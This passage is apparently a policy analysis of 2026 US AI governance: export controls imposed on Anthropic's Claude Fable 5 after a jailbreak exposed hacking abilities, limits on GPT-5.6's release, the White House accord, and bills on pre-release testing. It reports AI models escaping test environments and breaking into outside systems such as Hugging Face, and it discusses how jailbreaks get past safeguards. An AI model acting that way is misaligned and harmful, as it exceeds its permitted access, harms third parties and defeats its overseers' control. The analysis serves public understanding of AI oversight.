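- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

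The second ground fits badly because it concerns a short list of countries, while the letter restricted Canadians and Britons as much as Russians. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person.

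On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick about the procedure behind the first ground. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

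### Is using a model an export?

US export rules have long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States, even in conversation, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably qualify. But a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends requests to Anthropic's servers and receives answers, never the weights.

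In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, so long as the companies handed over no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would probably have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

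Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's most likely defence, that access to a model may eventually give away part of the technology through distillation. A foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own on the answers. The essay argues that this defence is unconvincing because the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

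*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such a tool might therefore itself be a controlled export. This argument could justify a ban on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers.

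On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a startup that uses Anthropic's models and has staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the order, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case after access returned, so no court ruled on the order. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, complained that an agency had shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department can still use the same legal theory against another developer, which would have to bring a new challenge.

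### Reckless company or overreaction?

The administration's account reached the public mainly through anonymous officials and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. One senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic responded in statements and through people close to the company.

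| | The administration and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak exposed | The full hacking abilities of the underlying model | A few minor flaws that other models could also find |
| What officials asked for | That the company fix the problem or withdraw the model | That it withdraw the models within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| How the company reacted | It brushed off the concerns, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the request | Executives were in touch within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything |
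| Why the letter followed | It was a last resort after hours of calls | It was a misunderstanding |

In the second and third rows, both sides may be describing the same calls. Anthropic's side denies refusing to *fix* the problem, while Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to *withdraw* Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic announced its repair on 30 June, so a repair within 90 minutes was not realistic, and the company could comply in time only by withdrawing the models.

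The disagreement about what the jailbreak exposed is more important, and Anthropic has the better evidence on it. Fable 5 had found several software flaws for the Amazon researchers and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic gave other models the same problems, several found the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

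Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But more than 80 security executives and experts also urged Lutnick to lift the controls, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that the abilities described in Amazon's report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

Anthropic's comparison covers only what the researchers had got out of Fable 5 so far. Officials might reasonably have feared that more work on the same weakness would yield something worse. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) separates two standards a government could apply, restricting a model only if it adds to what attackers can already do or restricting any model with a sensitive ability. The case for the broader standard is that nobody can "un-export" an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for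 proof may act too late. But that standard would also have covered GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale.

Kessler told Congress that the controls rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's centre for testing models. CAISI's opinion of Fable 5 is public only through Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see how CAISI's view of the old safeguards could have justified the ban, though the centre may have tested them only after the letter went out. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) attributes some of the original concern to reviewers at the National Security Agency, whose reasoning is not public either.

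### The return, in two steps

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, to use Mythos 5. Foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic could use it too. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

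For four days, the version with fewer safeguards was available while Fable 5, which had more, was banned. This made some sense because officials could vet a hundred organisations but not Fable 5's public customers, so only the safeguards would prevent those customers from misusing the model.

A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. If it blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone would need about 69 attempts for an even chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks ordinary programmers' harmless requests for help with coding and debugging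 more often.

### GPT-5.6 and the customers Washington vetted

While Fable 5 was offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which was not yet on sale. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

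OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for about a month and expected to stagger the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer. To choose customers for the limited launch on 26 June, OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) rated the model below "Critical" on the company's scale of cyber capability. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the most powerful version, Sol, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI complied with the request as the quickest way to a general release, but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

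CAISI then did more testing, with OpenAI's experts in Washington to answer questions, according to a source in Axios's *Scoop* (2026). The public launch followed on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the launch, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." That was legally correct, since OpenAI had received no letter like Anthropic's, but in practice most of its customers had waited until officials were satisfied.

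### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made four commitments when the controls ended:

1. **Access before release.** For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give chosen government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. They can test both before the broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
2. **Warnings about safeguards.** It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds so that officials can test them.
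3. **Joint research.** It will set up teams for shared priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
4. **A common standard.** It will work with the government and its competitors towards voluntary security and evaluation standards for the whole industry.

The first promise sets no minimum number of days, and Anthropic did not commit to withholding a model if the testers objected. American officials had also tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so earlier access alone might not have prevented the crisis. The second promise addresses what went wrong more directly, because it gives officials a way to discuss a jailbreak found after release.

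These promises have more force than the ones companies made to the White House in 2023. In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick tied the end of the controls to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for releasing future models. Anthropic's cooperation is voluntary under the executive order, but according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to do these things or if circumstances changed.

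Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. With an agreed scale in June, the company and the officials would at least have had specific criteria to discuss by phone.

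### Acting fast without a statute

The department took a model off the market three days after its release. No other government measure since 2023 has worked so quickly. California, for example, gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, that speed would have been very valuable.

The department was fast partly because it skipped steps that catch mistakes. It did not need other agencies to agree, and it gave Anthropic no written evidence to answer before the ban began. The restriction was also much broader than its stated purpose, since it was aimed at foreign intelligence services but took the model away from American customers too. More than 100 security researchers complained that it was hampering legitimate defensive work. Ending the ban took far longer than imposing it, and the four House members had to ask what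 criteria Lutnick would use to lift it and who would decide.

Secrecy made it hard for others to learn from the case. The first letter became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Other developers could not tell from it which test result would bring a similar letter, or how good their safeguards had to be. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, called this "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Kessler saw an advantage in the precedent. According to S&P Global, he told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer ignores the executive order's voluntary route. This threat may well make companies cooperate, but they cannot know in advance how much cooperation is enough.

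Anthropic had reason to suspect unequal treatment. It was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later support his denial to some extent, because they show that officials were worried about powerful hacking models in general. Still, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. The government has not published its criteria, so nobody outside it can check whether this difference is due to the models or to the companies' relations with Washington.

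Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute to set out that power and a transparent, fair process for using it. Bills in Congress would do this. The ban also worried foreign customers, who had no say in it. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed AI of its own.

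The method worked only because Anthropic kept both models on servers it controlled. Forrest (2026) points out in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that action after release may fail when a model's weights are already known. The law may not cover such a model either, because the export regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. Officials would have to send their letter before publication, and no federal law requires a developer to warn them.

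## The White House accord of September 2026

Export controls could take Claude Fable 5 off the market, but they did not address models that misbehaved during testing by their developers. In the summer of 2026, models from several American companies escaped such tests and gained access to outsiders' computers. On 29 September, the heads of six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise by the companies to control their models better and let outsiders check the controls. The name comes from an executive order issued the same day that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

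### The break-ins before the accord

In the best-known case, OpenAI's models escaped an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems from test environments, the latest in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta reported an incident in August. Britain's testing institute had a similar accident in July with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

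Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies whose models were involved. The companies deserve some credit for speaking up, but their accounts may be incomplete. OpenAI, for example, told California about more than 80 losses of control during testing, but only after a subpoena.

Two authorities are known to have pursued the companies. California sued OpenAI in November, and the European Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither had obtained or imposed a penalty by early December.

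The accord was the main response in Washington. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as the government's answer to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". Voters were also uneasy, five weeks before the midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

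### What the companies signed

Trump posted the accord on his social network, Truth Social. It has one page of text and one of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House's later list gives Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers were absent from the signatories.

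The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as it wants, during both training and deployment. This includes risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
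2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

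The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety.

The accord's scope fits the summer's accidents better than that of existing laws. It covers training, so it clearly applies to a model that escapes from an internal test. OpenAI apparently did not have to report the Hugging Face hack under California's SB 53, and lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act covers accidents during tests.

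The fourth layer also addresses a weakness of internal teams, which can do little if executives ignore them. On the day of the signing, Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, the internal team and the outside auditor would also report to directors, who could overrule the executives.

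The accord has no penalties, and no official is responsible for enforcing it. The signatories did not promise to tell the government about new models, report incidents to it, or wait before releasing a model. Suppose an auditor discovers, a week before a launch, that a company cannot reliably detect a model leaving its test environment. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes the problem. The company can still launch on schedule, and it does not have to tell the government, its customers or the other signatories.

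The phrase "as intended" is another weak point, because each company decides what it intends. A company with modest monitoring that works reliably could get a better report than a company with more ambitious monitoring. An audit of controls also doesn't settle whether a model is safe to release. A company's controls might all work while it prepares to sell a model that is dangerously good at hacking. The June executive order deals with such models, but it too leaves the release decision to the developer.

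### The task force and its deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. Within a week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

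The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI, which ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from that day. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the members also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability", the area most directly relevant to the summer's break-ins.

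The accord did not include any dates. The task force and the six companies set some at a meeting on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
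| End of December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | A published roadmap, with dates, for building technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | If possible, a first review of compliance by independent directors |

The last commitment is the least firm, because the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also leaves open whether the six companies will share one standard or each write their own.

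The companies may hire their auditors a month before they have standards to audit against, which is a little odd. Early hiring could be useful if the auditors point out weaknesses in the draft standards. However, an auditor who helps write a company's standard becomes less independent when judging the company by it.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies have not promised to publish the findings either. Outsiders should be able to check in January whether each company has hired an auditor and announced a roadmap, but they may never learn whether the auditor found that the controls worked.

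The task force may be turning into a regular channel between officials and the laboratories. At the December meeting, the two sides also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries about the security of cryptography. They repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

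Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors access before they agreed to the December deadlines. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

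In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements give outsiders a better chance of catching the kind of accident that happened in July. Someone with an employee's access may be able to see how a company isolates a model during a test and ask difficult questions before anything goes wrong. An auditor who came once a year to read documents would rely much more on what the company chose to show.

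The rights to redact could still matter a great deal. A company has good reason to keep the details of its monitoring system confidential, but an assessor may need to publish those same details to show that the system is weak. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay is milder because an assessor can refuse, though an organisation that wants to keep its access may be uncomfortable doing so. METR's Rif Saurous described this "soft pressure" to California's senators.

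Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but METR can only report what it finds. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the companies agreed to independent assessments in the accord without defining who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be hired to assess them. It could also accept a narrow scope, leave out the main risks and write a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of the assessors' work.

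Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who may assess would probably bring it business. Her objection is still sound, because the accord's wording would let two companies keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

Desai also distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from professional auditors, who know how to test a company's governance and evidence. METR is a technical evaluator. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", but the December commitment mentions only an auditor, so it is unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI have already met that commitment.

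In one attempt to combine the two skills, the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and AIUC (which certifies AI agents) now offer a conventional examination of a company's controls together with technical tests of its agents every quarter. Even quarterly testing may be too slow when leading companies release new models every few weeks. Krywko finds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

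### The case for self-regulation, and against it

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". That morning, he had said he did not want to "stifle" the technology. Vance made a similar case for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Huang argued at the White House that trust and innovation do not conflict, because companies earn trust through safety.

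This argument has some merit. The six companies signed ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, while California took a year to enact a weaker frontier bill after the governor vetoed its first. Two of the companies then let in outside assessors, which no American law required. The companies also have commercial reasons to prevent another break-in, including lawsuits and the risk of losing customers.

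But those companies had much the same reasons to be careful before July. OpenAI's models still got out, the victim noticed before the company did, and executives had reportedly dismissed warnings from their own staff. This is strong evidence against leaving safety to a company's management alone, but weaker evidence against the accord, which adds outside auditors and directors because management can fail. The voluntary commitments of 2023 are a better guide to what happens when nobody checks. Researchers found public evidence of only about half the promised measures on average.

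The administration's closeness to the industry is another reason to doubt the accord, which is backed only by political pressure from the White House. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. The donation makes it harder to trust that Trump would publicly shame the company for missing a deadline, though it doesn't show that OpenAI bought lenient treatment. A state might be more willing to act. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and a broken promise under the accord could lead to a similar claim.

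Microsoft did not sign the accord and has asked for much more. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, it complains that AI developers and countries are in a race "being run without rules". It wants companies to evaluate their own models, qualified outsiders to assess them, and governments to test them for the gravest risks. For models at the "true frontier", it wants the law to require the government tests before release. It argues that such models may have new abilities whose risks nobody understands well, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that private testers lack. Such a rule would apply first to the companies with the strongest models, several of which compete with Microsoft.

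Microsoft's proposal would fill the accord's largest gap, the lack of any public check on a release. It would not by itself have prevented the break-ins, which happened while companies were testing models for dangerous abilities. Government testers can make the same mistake, as Britain's accident showed. If Congress made testing before release compulsory, there would be more tests from which a model could escape, so the controls in the accord's first layer would become more important.

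The signatories accepted in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu read this as a declaration that the job was done.

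## Bills in Congress to require testing before release

On 29 September 2026, the day President Trump and six AI companies signed their voluntary accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a binding law on frontier models. One senator objected, and the bill went no further. By early December, Congress had not passed any law requiring a developer to tell the federal government about a new frontier model, let anyone test it, or wait before releasing it.

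Bullis (2026) wrote in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, though most do not deal with the release of frontier models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development.

Four other proposals give a good idea of what a binding American rule might look like:

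- Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, or S. 5061, in July.
- Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have had a bill before the Senate since September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes it as a mandatory federal review of the most powerful models.
- Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a bill for the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act.
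- Three senators were negotiating a bill in September: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text, but The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026) gives its main terms.

| | Warner | Hawley and Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
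|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | National Security Agency (NSA), and a public register | Energy Department | The public; Commerce Department for incidents and internal use | Unsettled |
| How long before release | At least 21 days | No fixed period | None: report due by the day of release | Unsettled |
| Who tests | NSA, other agencies and outside experts | Energy Department | The developer; licensed private assessors review the largest companies | Disputed |
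| Who can block a release | Nobody | Nobody, but a developer must take part before it deploys | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The government, subject to a court challenge |
| Penalty | At least $100,000 a day | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not published |
| Overrides state laws | No | No | Yes, with no end date | Yes |

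### Three weeks with the NSA

Warner's S. 5061 would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency would run a secure test-bed where researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could also try the model. For example, before attackers have the model, a power company could find out whether it can break into the company's systems.

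The bill would make the voluntary access in Trump's June order mandatory. It would also extend that access beyond models with hacking abilities to any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The bill has no compute threshold. A new board at NIST would work out how to test for these abilities.

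The NSA would have three weeks to learn about a model before its release, but could not block the release. It could give the company security guidance, which the company could ignore. Even if the agency found that the model could disable a hospital network, the company could still release it on schedule.

The penalty also has a large gap, because a company can avoid the fine by complying after it receives a notice. Before going to court, the attorney general must give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. A company that launched on 1 July without telling the agency, received a notice on 10 July and complied by 17 July would pay nothing, despite more than two weeks of sales. A developer that had published its model's weights would find it harder to escape the fine, because it could not recall the copies. A fine of $100,000 a day comes to $36.5 million a year,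 or about 0.2% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales, though the bill sets no maximum.

### Private assessors and an emergency power

Obernolte and Trahan started with a much longer text, a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which they released on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order. It would have written CAISI, the government's testing centre, into law and overridden state laws on model development for three years. Licensed private organisations would have audited frontier developers. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

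The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Like California's law, it would require a developer to publish a report, including any assessments of catastrophic risk, before or when it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Warner's bill would give the NSA access to a model at least three weeks before release, but the FRONTIER Act would give officials no right to early access. The Commerce Department would have to rely on the public report, which could appear as late as launch day.

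The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would see unredacted records and systems, and would report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months, regardless of when products launch. If a new ability made an earlier favourable finding invalid, the assessor would have to report that within seven days. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

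The assessor would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In a simple calculation, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has an expected damage of $1 billion, so it would pass if its developer could show $2 billion of expected benefits. Assessors would not have to apply the test this mechanically, but the definition gives no extra weight to irreversible harm. A company will also usually have better figures for its product's benefits than anyone has for the chance of a disaster.

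The bill would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, which would fix a problem that California ran into in July. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack if the models involved were above the compute threshold. The June draft also required developers to report failures of a model's safeguards, which might have covered the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, but the bill drops that requirement. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could lower it if it became outdated.

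The FRONTIER Act's strongest provision would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even while the developer is still training it or using it only in-house. The procedure has three steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, after hearing the company if there is time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hand over the evidence, carries the burden of proof, and has to decide within 30 days.
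3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on fresh findings. The department publishes the order, and the company can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

Under this procedure, Anthropic would have received written reasons for the Fable 5 ban and the conditions for lifting it, and four committees of Congress would have had a copy within three days. But an order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July without any court reviewing it, except on constitutional grounds, whereas the real ban ended after 18 days.

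The bill would also forbid officials from using any other law to restrict a model on the grounds of an imminent catastrophic risk. This appears to rule out another surprise letter like the one to Anthropic, although a future Secretary could argue that the ban does not cover the reason given in that letter, the danger of foreign military intelligence.

### September 2026

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly described the existential risks of their companies' products. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that their warnings revived bipartisan bills that had made little progress. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the Senate negotiators' bill was gaining support.

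The senators' draft would have given developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The Commerce Secretary could have asked a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty becomes outdated more slowly than a list of tests, but a company may not know what counts as reasonable until an official or a judge decides.

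The negotiators could not agree on who should test the models. The Next Web reported that Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was outside the talks and thought the emerging deal might be too weak. Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported her doubts on 11 September but still described the bill as the most likely route to action that year.

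Republican leaders then stated their opposition. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," and warned that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had settled on a plan.

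Trump was partly right about existing powers, since his administration had taken Fable 5 off the market in June. But the department used export controls, which do not require a developer to test a model or tell anyone about it. Johnson's objection to a moratorium also does not apply to most of these bills. Warner's bill would delay a launch by at most three weeks, and by less if the company gave access while still preparing the product.

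With no agreed bill, two senators tried unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, used it for his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch" controlled by the company. Kennedy said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections, and probably until the new Congress met (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

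Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could cause more delay, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

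Careful drafting could answer Paul's worry about scope, for example by setting a threshold for compute or spending. A harder problem is that a shutdown switch helps only if the company knows when to use it, and in July OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face too late. A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, which would at least allow someone outside the company to act.

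By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement, so his committee could not take up a bill until the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Warner made his request the same day. He asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act rather than S. 5061, which had no cosponsors, according to PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, and was waiting in Cruz's committee. The bill he chose would require access to a model 45 days before release, more than twice as long as in his July bill. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Two days later Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*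 (Belmore, 2026). Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat who had joined the request, argued in an interview for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) that Congress should set rules before something "horrifying" happened.

The two failed requests are poor evidence of how many senators support testing before release, because one senator could block a bill even if the other 99 favoured it. The sponsors had no quicker route, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the leadership did not schedule a vote on any of these.

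### Anthropic's draft bill

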